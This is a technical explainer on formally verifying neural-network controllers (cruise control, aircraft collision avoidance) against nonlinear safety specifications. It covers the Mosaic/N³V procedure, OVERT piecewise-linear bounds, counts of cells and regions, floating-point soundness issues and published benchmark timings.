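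The SAT solver stores the implications as "not a, or ā" and "not a̲, or a". When one alternative in a condition is false, the solver sets the other to true. If it sets ā to false, it then sets a to false, and then a̲. If it sets a̲ to true, it then sets a and ā to true. These steps require no arithmetic. The solver has to consider both values of a only in the band, where both conditions hold whatever the value of a. Teuber and colleagues also give the SAT solver known dependencies between linear atoms, such as that p ≥ 50 implies p ≥ 12.5.

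### The Mosaic procedure

Mosaic next divides the longer query into normalized ones that a linear verifier accepts. It treats every atom as a true/false variable, as DPLL(T) does, but gives priority to atoms that are linear and mention only inputs. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The SAT solver looks for truth values that make the whole formula true. An arithmetic solver checks along the way whether any real numbers fit them, so that impossible combinations drop out early.
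2. Mosaic fixes the values found for the linear input atoms. Together they describe a flat-sided region of the input space, called a cell here. Teuber and colleagues call it an *azulejo*, after the painted tiles of Spain and Portugal.
3. With the cell fixed, Mosaic lists all feasible combinations of the other linear atoms, which involve the network's output. Each combination describes one way to violate the specification, and Mosaic joins them with "or".
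4. For each of these combinations, it also lists the feasible truth values of the nonlinear atoms and stores them.
5. Mosaic then looks for a different cell and stops when there are none left.

Each cell yields one linear query for the verifier and one stored nonlinear condition.

Consider again the two-part rule for the cruise control. If p ≥ v²/200, the network must not accelerate, and otherwise it must brake at a deceleration of at least 90. With one chord and one tangent, Mosaic would produce three cells:

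| Cell | Share of the square | Violation in the linear query | Stored condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: p ≥ v/2 | 75.0% | acceleration above 0 | atom true |
| Band: v/2 − 12.5 ≤ p < v/2 | 10.9% | acceleration above 0, or above −90 | atom true and acceleration above 0, or atom false and acceleration above −90 |
| Outside: p < v/2 − 12.5 | 14.1% | acceleration above −90 | atom false |

The shares add up to 100%, compared with 110.9% for the two relaxed cases of the per-case method. This requires a third query, which is hardly worthwhile for a single atom.

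False alarms remain possible. For example, a network that brakes at 50 when the speed is 80 and the gap is 36 obeys the rule, but its acceleration of −50 satisfies the linear condition for the band. The stored condition reveals the false alarm because the atom is true at this point, so only an acceleration above 0 would be a violation. This works because Mosaic stores each truth value with its output condition, whereas a stored condition that allowed the atom to be either true or false would not exclude anything.

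### Why Mosaic fixes the inputs first

Classical DPLL(T) would pass each complete combination of truth values to the theory solver separately. This is inefficient for a verifier such as nnenum, whose main work is propagating a set of inputs through the network. Once nnenum has computed the reachable outputs, it can compare them with several unsafe regions without repeating the propagation.

Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram that has inputs on one axis, outputs on the other, and seven unsafe regions spread over three input regions. An enumeration of the unsafe regions one by one would compute the reachable outputs three times for the first input region, three times for the second and twice for the third. Mosaic produces three queries, one per input region, each of which lists all the unsafe outputs for that region. (The visits in the paper's account add up to eight, not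 seven. This would make sense if one unsafe region extended over two input regions, but the paper does not comment on it.)

Labeling every atom as a linear input atom turns Mosaic into ordinary DPLL(T), because every combination is then its own cell. The labels therefore allow Mosaic to group the cases.

This grouping removes repetition when one input region has several unsafe output conditions, which can happen even in a purely linear query. The global bounds remove the repetition that arises when the relaxed versions of two nonlinear cases would overlap. Without the bounds, Mosaic could still split a nonlinear query and drop the polynomial atoms, but with nothing in their place, the linear queries would produce many false alarms.

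The aircraft networks score nine possible advisories, and the initial query compares the scores in pairs. Nine scores can be in 362,880 different orders, but the advisory depends only on which score is highest. To avoid this further source of repetition, Teuber and colleagues introduced atoms of the form "score i is the highest", so the solver does not have to list the orders.

### Do the cells really not overlap?

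Mosaic's enumeration has to cover every solution, and it should not cover any input twice. Teuber and colleagues state a proposition for each.

The correctness proposition is that a point satisfies the query if and only if it satisfies some cell's linear query together with its stored condition. Any point that satisfies the query makes each atom true or false. The resulting combination is feasible because the point satisfies it, so an exhaustive enumeration must cover it. The linear input atoms place the point in a cell, the output atoms match one of the alternatives in that cell's query, and the nonlinear atoms match the stored condition. Conversely, Mosaic lists only combinations that make the whole formula true, so any point that satisfies one of them satisfies the query.

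Flatness, the paper's non-overlap proposition, means that no input lies in two cells. The proof assumes that each cell assigns a truth value to every atom. Two different cells must then assign different values to at least one atom, such as x ≥ 3, and no input can satisfy both x ≥ 3 and x < 3.

This argument works only if the disagreement concerns a *linear* input atom. The braking condition p ≥ v²/200 involves only inputs but is not linear. It can be true or false in the band, so if its value helped define the cell, Mosaic would list the band twice, which is the repetition the global bounds were meant to remove. Read literally, the paper's formula for the set of queries has this problem, because it distinguishes combinations by all their input atoms and omits the nonlinear ones only from the resulting linear query. The accompanying text describes a procedure that fixes only the linear input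 atoms, and the proof is valid for that procedure.

The assumption that every atom has a value causes more trouble, because N³V uses partial assignments. It leaves out atoms whose value makes no difference, which can merge several cells into one. The step-function bound shows the benefit. Its under-approximation of the braking condition was

(v > 50 and p ≥ 50) or (v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5).

The lines v = 50, p = 50 and p = 12.5 cut the square into six rectangles. At speeds up to 50, every gap of at least 12.5 satisfies the under-approximation, so the atom p ≥ 50 is unnecessary there. Omitting it merges two rectangles and reduces the number of cells to five.

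However, careless merging creates overlaps. The under-approximation is true at any speed if p ≥ 50, and it is also true if v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5. If these two conditions were used as cells, the cells would share all points with a speed of at most 50 and a gap of at least 50, which make up a quarter of the square.

Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere (2024), in *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses*, study how to list the solutions of a logical formula using partial assignments. They call an enumeration disjoint if every two assignments contradict each other on at least one variable. In Mosaic, the contradiction must again concern a linear input atom. In the query "(x ≥ 3 and the network accelerates) or (y ≥ 1 and the network brakes)", where x and y are inputs, the bracketed groups contradict each other only about the output, so the cells x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 1 still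 overlap. Mosaic therefore needs an enumeration that is disjoint after projection onto the linear input atoms, meaning that it remains disjoint when all other atoms are ignored.

Solvers usually prevent repetition with blocking clauses, which are conditions that exclude a solution once the solver has found it. After the cell "p ≥ 50", the solver would add "p < 50" to the formula. The next cell would be "p < 50, v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5", which doesn't overlap with the first. But the solver must keep the atom p < 50 in this description even if the original formula doesn't need it. Blocking clauses also accumulate, and Spallitta and colleagues point out that a solver may need exponentially many. Their solvers instead reverse the most recent decision after each solution, which moves through the possibilities in order without repeating any. They shorten assignments only in ways that preserve this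 order.

Teuber and colleagues do not describe how N³V keeps its partial assignments from overlapping. The definition their procedure uses allows overlapping sets, and their example enumeration leaves out an atom, although the proof of non-overlap assumes that every atom is assigned. The proposition is therefore proven for complete assignments, but whether it holds for N³V depends on implementation details. Overlap would make the tool slower but would not affect the safety proofs, because correctness requires only that the cells cover every solution.

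### How many cells can there be?

If the cells do not overlap, the linear verifier explores each input in only one query, but there may be many queries. Each nonlinear atom divides the range into three classes, so k atoms can produce up to 3^k combinations of classes, compared with 2^k true/false cases. For 20 atoms, that is about 3.5 billion combinations, compared with about 1 million true/false cases.

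Geometry usually keeps the number much smaller. Stanley (2006), in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, counts the regions that lines cut out of a plane by adding the lines one at a time. A new line that crosses j earlier lines at separate points runs through j + 1 regions and cuts each in two. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, m lines create

1 + m + m(m − 1)/2

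regions, and any other arrangement creates fewer. Twenty lines thus give at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions.

With more inputs, hyperplanes (flat boundaries with one dimension less than the space) take the place of lines. A new hyperplane H adds one region for every piece into which the earlier hyperplanes cut H itself. If N(m, d) is the largest possible number of regions for m hyperplanes in d dimensions, then

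N(m, d) = N(m − 1, d) + N(m − 1, d − 1).

Without any hyperplanes there is one region. Induction then gives

N(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of m. For a fixed number of inputs, this grows like m^d, which is polynomial in m. It grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Most regions from 20 hyperplanes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 211 |
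| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

The number m counts linear input atoms, and a nonlinear atom contributes several. Suppose k atoms each require the gap p to be at least some quadratic function of v, and each has one chord and one tangent at the midpoint of the range. Each atom's chord and tangent are parallel, so the 2k lines form at most 2k² + 1 cells, or 801 for 20 atoms. At most 401 true/false combinations of the same 20 atoms can occur, so a per-case method that discards the impossible combinations exactly would need about half as many queries, though its queries would overlap.

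The bound does not help when the number of inputs grows with the number of atoms. With 20 separate pairs of cars, each pair can be inside, in the band or outside independently of the others, so all 3.5 billion combinations can occur. If the query treats every true/false combination as a separate case and each band covers 10% of its range, per-case approximation needs about a million queries and explores each point 6.7 times on average. Global approximation explores each point once but may need over 3,000 times as many queries. Although this is the clearest example of exponential repetition, global approximation could well be slower here, because every query takes time to set up and solve.

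A verifier can explore each point only once and still repeat work. A ReLU network is affine on regions that don't depend on the bounds on the safety condition. If the boundary between two cells crosses one of these regions, the verifier processes part of the region in one query and part in the other. Smaller cells are usually easier to verify because fewer ReLU units can switch inside them, but dividing the input space always adds some overhead.

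### What the published query counts measure

Teuber and colleagues report how many queries Mosaic produces for the cruise control and for eight aircraft networks, each of which handles the situation after a particular earlier advisory. These are four of the results, with the coarsest setting for the bounds:

| System | Combinations allowed by logic | Also feasible in arithmetic | Queries after grouping |
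|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Aircraft, after "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more" | 451.3 billion | 58,800 | 12,500 |
| Aircraft, after "strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

A single query for the cruise control listed up to ten ways to violate the specification.

The paper presents these numbers as a comparison with DNNV, a framework that Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) built to make properties and networks usable with 13 verifiers. When a verifier does not support a property, DNNV rewrites the property as a set of simpler problems that together have the same answer. Teuber and colleagues describe its method as simple expansion, which turns "(A or B) and (C or D)" into the four combinations AC, AD, BC and BD. Each further bracket multiplies the number of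 combinations, so a deeply nested formula can produce a very long list.

DNNV does not support nonlinear properties, so they did not run it on these queries. Instead, they took the logical structure of the query from Mosaic and estimated how many combinations of linear atoms satisfy it. The resulting figure of 39 trillion is an upper limit for a rewriting system that expands the query naively, and they acknowledge that DNNV's rules might produce fewer combinations.

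Most of the drop from 39 trillion to 19,000 comes from arithmetic, which reduces the count by a factor of about 585 million. Grouping by cell reduces it by a further factor of only 3.5, and by between 3.4 and 5.8 across all the reported queries. A system based on expansion could also discard infeasible combinations, but it would have to generate them first. N³V checks feasibility during the search, so one contradiction can eliminate many combinations at once. It needed only about 78,500 of these checks for the largest case.

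The saving from grouping is still useful when each query involves propagating a set of inputs through a network with 270 ReLU units. However, these numbers can't be used to compare global with per-case approximation, because all three columns describe a query that already contains the global bounds.

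## How are the global bounds computed, and do they survive rounding errors?

Mosaic's guarantee holds only if the two bounds for each nonlinear atom are valid at every point of R. N³V builds these bounds with OVERT, an algorithm that encloses a nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. Sidrane and colleagues designed it for equations of motion, but the same steps also work for the polynomials in a safety condition.

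### Rewriting the formula

OVERT computes bounds only for functions of one variable, so it first breaks a formula into small steps and gives each intermediate result its own auxiliary variable. For sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z between 1 and 2, the steps are:

- t₁ = x²
- t₂ = log z
- t₃ = t₁ + y − t₂
- result = sin(t₃)

The third step is already linear, so OVERT leaves it unchanged. The other three each apply a nonlinear function to a single variable. OVERT replaces each of these equations with two inequalities. For example, instead of requiring t₁ = x², it requires t₁ to lie between a lower and an upper bound on x². The true values always satisfy these inequalities, so the approximation loses no solutions.

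A product such as v·a depends on two variables. OVERT uses the identity

x·y = exp(log x + log y),

which holds for positive x and y and contains only one-variable functions and a sum. Speeds and accelerations can be negative, so OVERT first rescales each factor to run from ξ to 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive number. For closing speeds from −200 to 200 and accelerations from −100 to 100, the new variables are

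v′ = (v + 200)/400 + ξ and a′ = (a + 100)/200 + ξ.

Solving for v and a and multiplying out gives v·a as 80,000·v′·a′ plus linear terms, so only v′·a′ needs the logarithms. The method works for any product, but errors accumulate. An error in the sum of the logarithms becomes a percentage error in v′·a′, and the factor of 80,000 magnifies it.

Writing the formula differently sometimes avoids the product. For example, the cruise-control condition contains (v + aT)²/(2B). If the square is left unexpanded, the numerator is the square of one auxiliary variable, t = v + aT, and needs no logarithms.

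### Chords and tangents

OVERT next divides the input range of each one-variable function into parts where the function is convex (bends upward) and parts where it is concave (bends downward). In the example above, the sine of t₃ is concave from about 1.3 to π and convex from π to about 6. Chords bound a convex part from above and tangents bound it from below, and the reverse holds for a concave part.

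One chord across a wide interval is a loose bound, so OVERT uses n shorter ones and places the breakpoints x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ to minimise the area between the chords and the curve. The area under one chord is its width times the average of the heights at its two ends. Moving the breakpoint xᵢ changes only the two chords that meet there. Setting the derivative of their combined area to zero gives

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

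At the best breakpoint, the curve therefore has the same slope as the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints. For a parabola, this puts each breakpoint halfway between its neighbours, so all the pieces are equally wide. For other functions, OVERT solves the equations numerically. Sidrane and colleagues did not prove that the solution always minimises the area, though it did in the cases they observed.

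The best tangent within a piece touches the curve at the piece's midpoint. The area under a straight line over the piece is the piece's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best tangent is the highest one there. No tangent to a convex curve rises above the curve, and only the midpoint tangent reaches it at the midpoint. OVERT then places the breakpoints where neighbouring tangents cross.

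For the braking curve v²/200 with speeds from 0 to 100, divide the range into n equal pieces of width h = 100/n. On the piece from s to s + h, the chord has slope (2s + h)/200. The curve has the same slope at the midpoint of the piece, so the chord and the midpoint tangent are parallel. The vertical distance between them is

h²/800 = 12.5/n².

Doubling the number of pieces divides the distance by four.

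OVERT's tangents are slightly looser than this because the first and last tangents on each convex or concave part must touch the curve at the ends of that part. This rule prevents a jump where a convex part meets a concave part and one of the bounds changes from tangents to chords. Chords begin and end on the curve, but a midpoint tangent is off the curve at the ends of its piece. OVERT's formulas apply the rule even to a function like v²/200, which is convex everywhere.

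With two pieces, the tangents to the braking curve then touch it at 0 and at 100. The lower bound is zero up to a speed of 50 and v − 50 after that. At a speed of 50 it is 12.5 below the curve, as far as a single midpoint tangent ever gets. In general, the end pieces for a parabola come out half as wide as the others, and n of OVERT's tangents are exactly as tight as n − 1 midpoint tangents:

| Pieces | Largest gap below the curve, midpoint tangents | Largest gap below the curve, OVERT's rule |
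|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.13 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The rule thus costs one extra segment per part, which matters only if there are few segments.

Finally, OVERT writes each bound as a single expression. It assigns to every breakpoint a "hat" function, which equals 1 at that breakpoint, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring ones and stays at 0 beyond them. The bound is the sum of the hats, each multiplied by the height of the bound at its breakpoint. With breakpoints at 0, 50 and 100, the upper bound on the braking curve has heights 0, 12.5 and 50, which gives

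12.5·max(0, min(v/50, (100 − v)/50)) + 50·max(0, (v − 50)/50).

At a speed of 75, both hat functions equal one half, so the bound is 31.25, while the curve is at 28.125. Verifiers for ReLU networks can handle expressions that contain a max, because max(f, g) equals g + max(0, f − g), and max(0, f − g) is a ReLU.

### How N³V removes max and min

Mosaic needs linear atoms joined by "and" and "or", so N³V must eliminate the maxima and minima. It uses one method when a breakpoint depends on a single variable and another when it depends on several.

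If the breakpoint lies on one variable, N³V splits the condition there. With two midpoint tangents, the over-approximation of p ≥ v²/200 becomes

(v ≤ 50 and p ≥ v/4 − 3.125) or (v > 50 and p ≥ 3v/4 − 28.125).

Different atoms in a query can have breakpoints close together, such as 50 and 50.3, and each would add its own boundary between cells. Teuber and colleagues therefore let the two sides of a breakpoint overlap by a small ε. With ε = 0.5, the conditions on the speed for the breakpoint at 50 become v ≤ 50.5 and v > 49.5. These thresholds are valid for any breakpoint between 49.5 and 50.5, because the two sides still cover every speed and each linear piece still applies everywhere it has to.

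The overlap makes the condition slightly weaker, which is harmless in an over-approximation. An under-approximation must become stronger instead, so it has to require both linear pieces in the overlap. One way to do this is to over-approximate the negated atom and then negate the result. Teuber and colleagues say only that they swap the upper and lower bounds for under-approximations.

If a maximum involves linear functions f and g of several variables, splitting would create a slanted boundary. N³V instead replaces max(f, g) with a single linear upper bound. To derive it, write

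max(f, g) = g + max(0, d), where d = f − g.

Let D_f be the largest value of f − g over the range and D_g the largest value of g − f, and assume both are positive. (Otherwise one function is never smaller than the other, and it is the maximum everywhere.) Then d runs from −D_g to D_f. The function max(0, d) is convex, so the chord between the ends of this interval lies above it. The chord rises from 0 at d = −D_g to D_f at d = D_f:

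max(0, d) ≤ D_f·(d + D_g)/(D_f + D_g).

Adding g to both sides gives

max(f, g) ≤ μf + (1 − μ)g + c, with μ = D_f/(D_f + D_g) and c = D_f·D_g/(D_f + D_g).

The bound is loosest where f = g, where it exceeds the maximum by exactly c. Teuber and colleagues say the formula is new to the best of their knowledge, but neural-network verifiers already use the underlying chord. It is the upper side of the "triangle relaxation", which encloses a ReLU unit in a triangle when its input can be positive or negative.

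The constant c appears to be misprinted in their paper. The formula needs the difference between f and g at the same point, but the printed version takes f where f − g is largest and g where g − f is largest. For example, let f = x and g = −x for x from −1 to 3, so their maximum is |x|. Then D_f = 6 and D_g = 2, so μ = 3/4. The corrected formula gives c = 3/2 and the bound x/2 + 3/2, which equals |x| at both ends of the interval and lies above it in between. The printed formula gives c = 1/2 and the bound x/2 + 1/2, which falls below |x| at x = 3, where the bound is 2 and |x| is 3.

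The published proof repeats the misprint, but the two equations from which it derives μ and c give the correct value, so the lemma is sound once the constant is corrected. A tool that used the printed constant would be unsound, so anyone who relies on N³V should check which constant its code uses.

A single linear bound can be very loose over a wide range, which affects how best to write a formula. With B = 100 and T = 0.1, the square (v + aT)²/(2B) reaches 220.5 at two opposite corners of the range, where v + aT is 210 or −210. A linear upper bound must be at least 220.5 at both corners, and therefore also at their midpoint, v = a = 0, where the square is zero. Using more chords doesn't help if N³V then merges them into one linear bound.

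Multiplying out the square gives terms in v² and a², each of which N³V can split on one variable, and the mixed term v·a/1000. By the same argument, a linear upper bound on the mixed term must be at least 20 at the centre, which is still loose but much tighter than 220.5. Leaving the square unexpanded saves OVERT a product but can therefore give N³V looser bounds.

### OvertPoly, a successor to OVERT

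*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) changes how the method combines one-variable bounds. Its algorithm, OvertPoly, still uses OVERT's chords and tangents for functions of one variable. It then builds an explicit enclosure of the whole function over its inputs, instead of turning products into logarithms and linking the pieces through auxiliary variables as OVERT does.

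OvertPoly lays a grid over the input range and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It divides the grid into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, and interpolates linearly inside each one. To add two functions, it adds their lower values together and their upper values together at every grid point. To subtract one function from another, it subtracts the second function's upper value from the first's lower value to get the new lower value, and the second's lower value from the first's upper value to get the new upper value.

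Multiplication and division need more care because the product of two linear functions is not linear. OvertPoly first finds the smallest and largest possible result in each grid cell. At each grid point, it then uses the lowest minimum and the highest maximum among the cells that touch that point. For example, if x and y both range from 0 to 2 and the grid lines are at 0, 1 and 2, the point (1, 1) touches four cells. The lowest value of x·y in any of them is 0 and the highest is 4, so the bounds at this point are 0 and 4, although the true value is 1.

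Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can be conservative. They tighten it with McCormick envelopes, four linear inequalities that enclose a product over a box. For the full square in this example, the envelopes narrow the range at (1, 1) to between 0 and 2.

The encoding must also specify which triangle contains the current input. The basic version uses one yes/no variable per triangle, while a more compact version numbers the triangles in binary, so 1,000 triangles need only 10 variables. The grid still grows quickly with the number of inputs: with ten points along each axis, two inputs need 100 grid points and four need 10,000.

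Akinwande and colleagues report that OvertPoly outperformed both OVERTVerify, the verifier built on OVERT, and CORA, a widely used tool that propagates sets of states through a system. The benchmarks compared complete verifiers on control systems over many time steps, so they don't measure how much the new enclosures would improve a framework like Mosaic, which checks a single decision of the network. Mosaic would also have to turn the sides of the triangles into linear input atoms, and each new atom can split cells.

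### Rounding errors in the bounds

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 decimal digits in the common "double precision" format). OVERT's chords and tangents touch the curve, so even a tiny rounding error at those points can put a bound on the wrong side of the curve.

If the numerical solver places a breakpoint badly, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid, because any chord of a convex curve lies above it. Badly placed tangents are also valid, but neighbouring ones may no longer meet. OVERT closes the gap by moving both segments to the higher of the two heights for an upper bound, or the lower for a lower bound.

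Errors in the heights are more serious. Suppose a chord of the braking curve ends at a speed of 33.33, where the curve's height is 5.5544, and a program that keeps only two decimals stores 5.55. The chord should be an upper bound, but its endpoint is now below the curve. A car with a gap of 5.552 at this speed can no longer brake in time, yet the under-approximation classifies its state as safe. If the query is for states where the gap is too small, the linear verifier misses this violation. Mosaic's final exact check cannot recover it, because that check only examines counterexamples that the linear verifier has found.

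OVERT guards against this by raising every upper bound and lowering every lower bound by a small amount ε. (N³V uses a different ε to merge breakpoints.) In the example above, raising the chord by 0.01 restores a valid bound. The numbers in Sidrane and colleagues' pendulum example also imply a gap of 0.01. For values near 1, a single rounding error in double precision is about 10⁻¹⁶, roughly 10¹⁴ times smaller than this gap.

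A fixed gap helps against rounding errors but doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold, because the errors grow with the size of the numbers and a long calculation can amplify them. The gap also doesn't protect against a mistake about where a function changes from convex to concave. Such a mistake would make OVERT draw a chord where it needs a tangent, and the resulting error could be much larger than ε. The original implementation avoids these mistakes by supporting a limited list of functions whose curvature it can work out, including sine, cosine, logarithms and powers. OvertPoly uses interval methods, which account for rounding, to search for the points where the second derivative is zero.

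A more rigorous alternative, which Sidrane and colleagues also mention, is to verify the finished bounds independently. This is straightforward for polynomials with rational coefficients. For example, v²/200 is convex, so a program can confirm that a line with rational coefficients lies above it between two speeds just by comparing the two at the endpoints in exact fractions. The bounds can then be computed by any fast method, even an unreliable one.

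### Rounding errors in the verifier

Even if the bounds are correct, an error in the linear verifier can make the result wrong. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* notes that verifiers typically use floating-point arithmetic because they would otherwise be too slow, and that attackers could exploit the resulting errors. For example, a solver might wrongly treat a thin region as empty when it contains a violation.

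Numerical errors may have produced wrong results in Sidrane and colleagues' comparison with NNV. On a pendulum benchmark, NNV's sets of reachable states grew to a size of about a million. From the 21st time step on, the sets no longer contained the true states, and by the 24th they had collapsed into lines. Sidrane and colleagues think numerical errors are the likely cause, but a fault in the extension they wrote so that NNV could handle this kind of system could also be responsible.

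When OVERT uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest value of a quantity, it takes the solver's "dual" bound, which the true minimum cannot fall below, rather than the best solution found so far. Stopping the search slightly early can therefore only make the result more cautious. But the solver calculates this bound in floating-point arithmetic too, so there is still a small risk that rounding errors make it wrong.

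Proof-producing verifiers go further. Along with the answer "unsatisfiable", they supply a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear constraints, the proof is a list of multipliers. Suppose a branch of the search contains the constraints

p ≥ v/2, v ≥ 60 and p ≤ 20.

Multiplying the second constraint by 1/2 gives v/2 ≥ 30. Together with the first constraint, this means p ≥ 30, which contradicts p ≤ 20. The checker needs only the multipliers 1, 1/2 and 1, and it can redo the sums in exact arithmetic without solving anything.

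The multipliers may contain rounding errors. If the solver returns 0.4999 instead of 1/2, the speed v no longer cancels completely, and the sum becomes −0.0001·v ≥ 9.994. This is still impossible, because v is positive. The contradiction is valid as long as no values within the variables' limits satisfy the inequality that remains.

A full proof also records how the verifier split the problem at ReLU units and includes such a list for every branch, so it can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes a way to remove intermediate facts that the proof doesn't use. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and shortened checking times by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer. Such proofs are therefore practical for some problems, at least where the verifier relies on linear programming and case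 splits.

They do not carry over directly to N³V. Because nnenum propagates sets of inputs, a proof would also have to certify the propagation, and even then it would cover only the linear queries. A complete certificate for Mosaic would also have to show that the bounds are valid, that the cells cover every case and that the exact solver correctly dismissed the false alarms.

### Rounding errors in the network

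A deployed network also computes in floating-point arithmetic, whereas most verifiers analyse an idealised network that uses exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should analyse the deployed network instead, because a verifier can be sound for the full-precision model and still give no guarantee for the deployed one.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ leaves 10¹⁶ unchanged because the format has no room for the last digit, so subtracting 10¹⁶ afterwards gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Two chips or software libraries that add up a layer's inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

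One response is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies how well existing software verifiers do this. It observes that they scale poorly to large networks, so practitioners either verify infinite-precision models instead or only test. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the mismatch between infinite-precision models and floating-point execution for robustness certificates, which guarantee that small changes to an input do not change a network's answer.

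For a small controller, a safety margin might be enough. Suppose one can prove that the acceleration the car computes never differs from the ideal network's output a by more than δ. The query can then include a second acceleration a*, anywhere between a − δ and a + δ, and require a* to violate the safety condition. This adds only two linear atoms. If the query is unsatisfiable, the proof also covers the rounded output.

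The cruise control shows a limit of this approach. On the edge of the invariant, at a gap of 2 and a closing speed of 20, only full braking is safe. Any margin, however small, includes an acceleration that is not permitted, so the verifier would report a violation for every network, even a perfect one. The safety proof would first have to permit a range of accelerations there, for example by assuming slightly weaker brakes than the car has.

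## How much does a tighter global approximation cost?

OVERT's bounds are valid with any number of pieces, so the user has to choose how many to use. More pieces make the band thinner, so the linear verifier reports fewer false violations. But each piece adds linear atoms to the query, and these divide the whole input range into more cells, even where the network is clearly safe.

### How thickness and cell count scale

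Suppose a chord joins two points on the curve of a smooth function f, at s and s + h. At any x between them, the vertical distance between chord and curve is

½·|f″(ξ)|·(x − s)·(s + h − x)

for some point ξ in the piece. The product of the two brackets is largest halfway along, where it equals h²/4. If the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the distance is therefore at most Mh²/8. A tangent at the midpoint has the same limit, because a curve departs from its tangent by at most M/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, which here is at most h/2. With n equal pieces, h is the width of the range divided by n, so the thickness of the band falls as 1/n², as it does for the braking curve.

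The number of cells depends on how many inputs have breakpoints. The braking condition needs them only for the closing speed, so twice as many pieces cut the range into twice as many strips. The full cruise-control specification also contains the product of the gap and the acceleration, which can add breakpoints along the gap. In general, n pieces along each of d inputs produce n^d boxes, some of which the bounds divide further. Doubling n makes the band four times thinner but can multiply the number of cells by 2^d:

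| Band thinner by a factor of | Pieces per input | Cells, 1 input | Cells, 2 inputs | Cells, 3 inputs | Cells, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ×2 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×32 |
| 16 | ×4 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 | ×1,024 |
| 100 | ×10 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | ×100,000 |

Using more pieces mostly adds boxes that the braking curve doesn't pass through. With speeds and gaps from 0 to 100 and ten pieces along each axis, the curve passes through 14 of the 100 boxes. With twenty pieces, it passes through 29 of 400. In the other 371 boxes, the braking condition is either true throughout or false throughout, so dividing them further gains almost nothing.

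A simple model gives an idea of the best number of pieces. Suppose each cell takes a fixed time A to verify, and false violations take a total time of B/n², in proportion to the thickness of the band. The total time A·n^d + B/n² is smallest at

n = (2B/(dA))^(1/(d+2)).

With two inputs the exponent is 1/4, so the best number of pieces doubles only when false violations take 16 times as long to handle. With five inputs, they must take 128 times as long. The model is crude, partly because it ignores that smaller cells are usually quicker to verify. Still, it suggests that a few pieces are often enough, and that running time should first fall and then rise as n grows.

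### The measurements on the cruise-control networks

Teuber and colleagues measured this trade-off on three cruise-control networks, and theirs appears to be the only published measurement for constraints in a specification. One network has two layers of 64 ReLU units and another has four such layers. The third is the four-layer network after further training, which concentrated on states where N³V had found unsafe actions. They ran N³V without the linear bounds and then with OVERT's setting N, the number of pieces per convex or concave part, at 1, 2 and 3:

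| Setting | Two layers | Four layers | Four layers, retrained | False regions, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| N = 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| N = 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| N = 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

The last column counts the regions where the linear verifier reported a violation but an exact check found none. The paper gives this count only for the four-layer network before retraining. That network chooses unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and N³V lists all of them, so the running times also include time spent on real violations.

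Using one piece instead of none cut the running time for every network, by 28% for the two-layer network, 62% for the four-layer network and 55% for the retrained one. Teuber and colleagues explain that a larger network produces more false regions for the exact solver to process, so excluding them early saves more time. On a small network, building the bounds takes a larger share of the total time.

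Running time follows no consistent trend beyond one piece. The two-layer network was fastest at N = 1 and the retrained network at N = 2, and both results fit a curve that falls and then rises. The four-layer network does not fit that curve, because at N = 2 it took longer than with no bounds and produced almost as many false regions. At N = 3 it produced the fewest false regions of any setting but took 60% longer than at N = 1.

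### Why more pieces can make things worse

Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. The first is that tighter bounds produce more queries, each with its own overhead. They published the number of queries only for N = 1, so readers cannot check how quickly it grew.

The second is the single linear bound that N³V uses to replace each maximum over several variables. More pieces mean more maxima to replace, and the errors from these bounds can add up.

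The term (v + aT)²/200 from the cruise-control specification shows how this can happen if we leave the square unexpanded. The variable t = v + aT ranges from −210 to 210. With one piece, the upper bound is a horizontal chord at 220.5. With three pieces, the bound has heights 220.5, 24.5, 24.5 and 220.5 at the breakpoints t = −210, −70, 70 and 210. OVERT writes this bound as a sum of four hat functions, one for each breakpoint.

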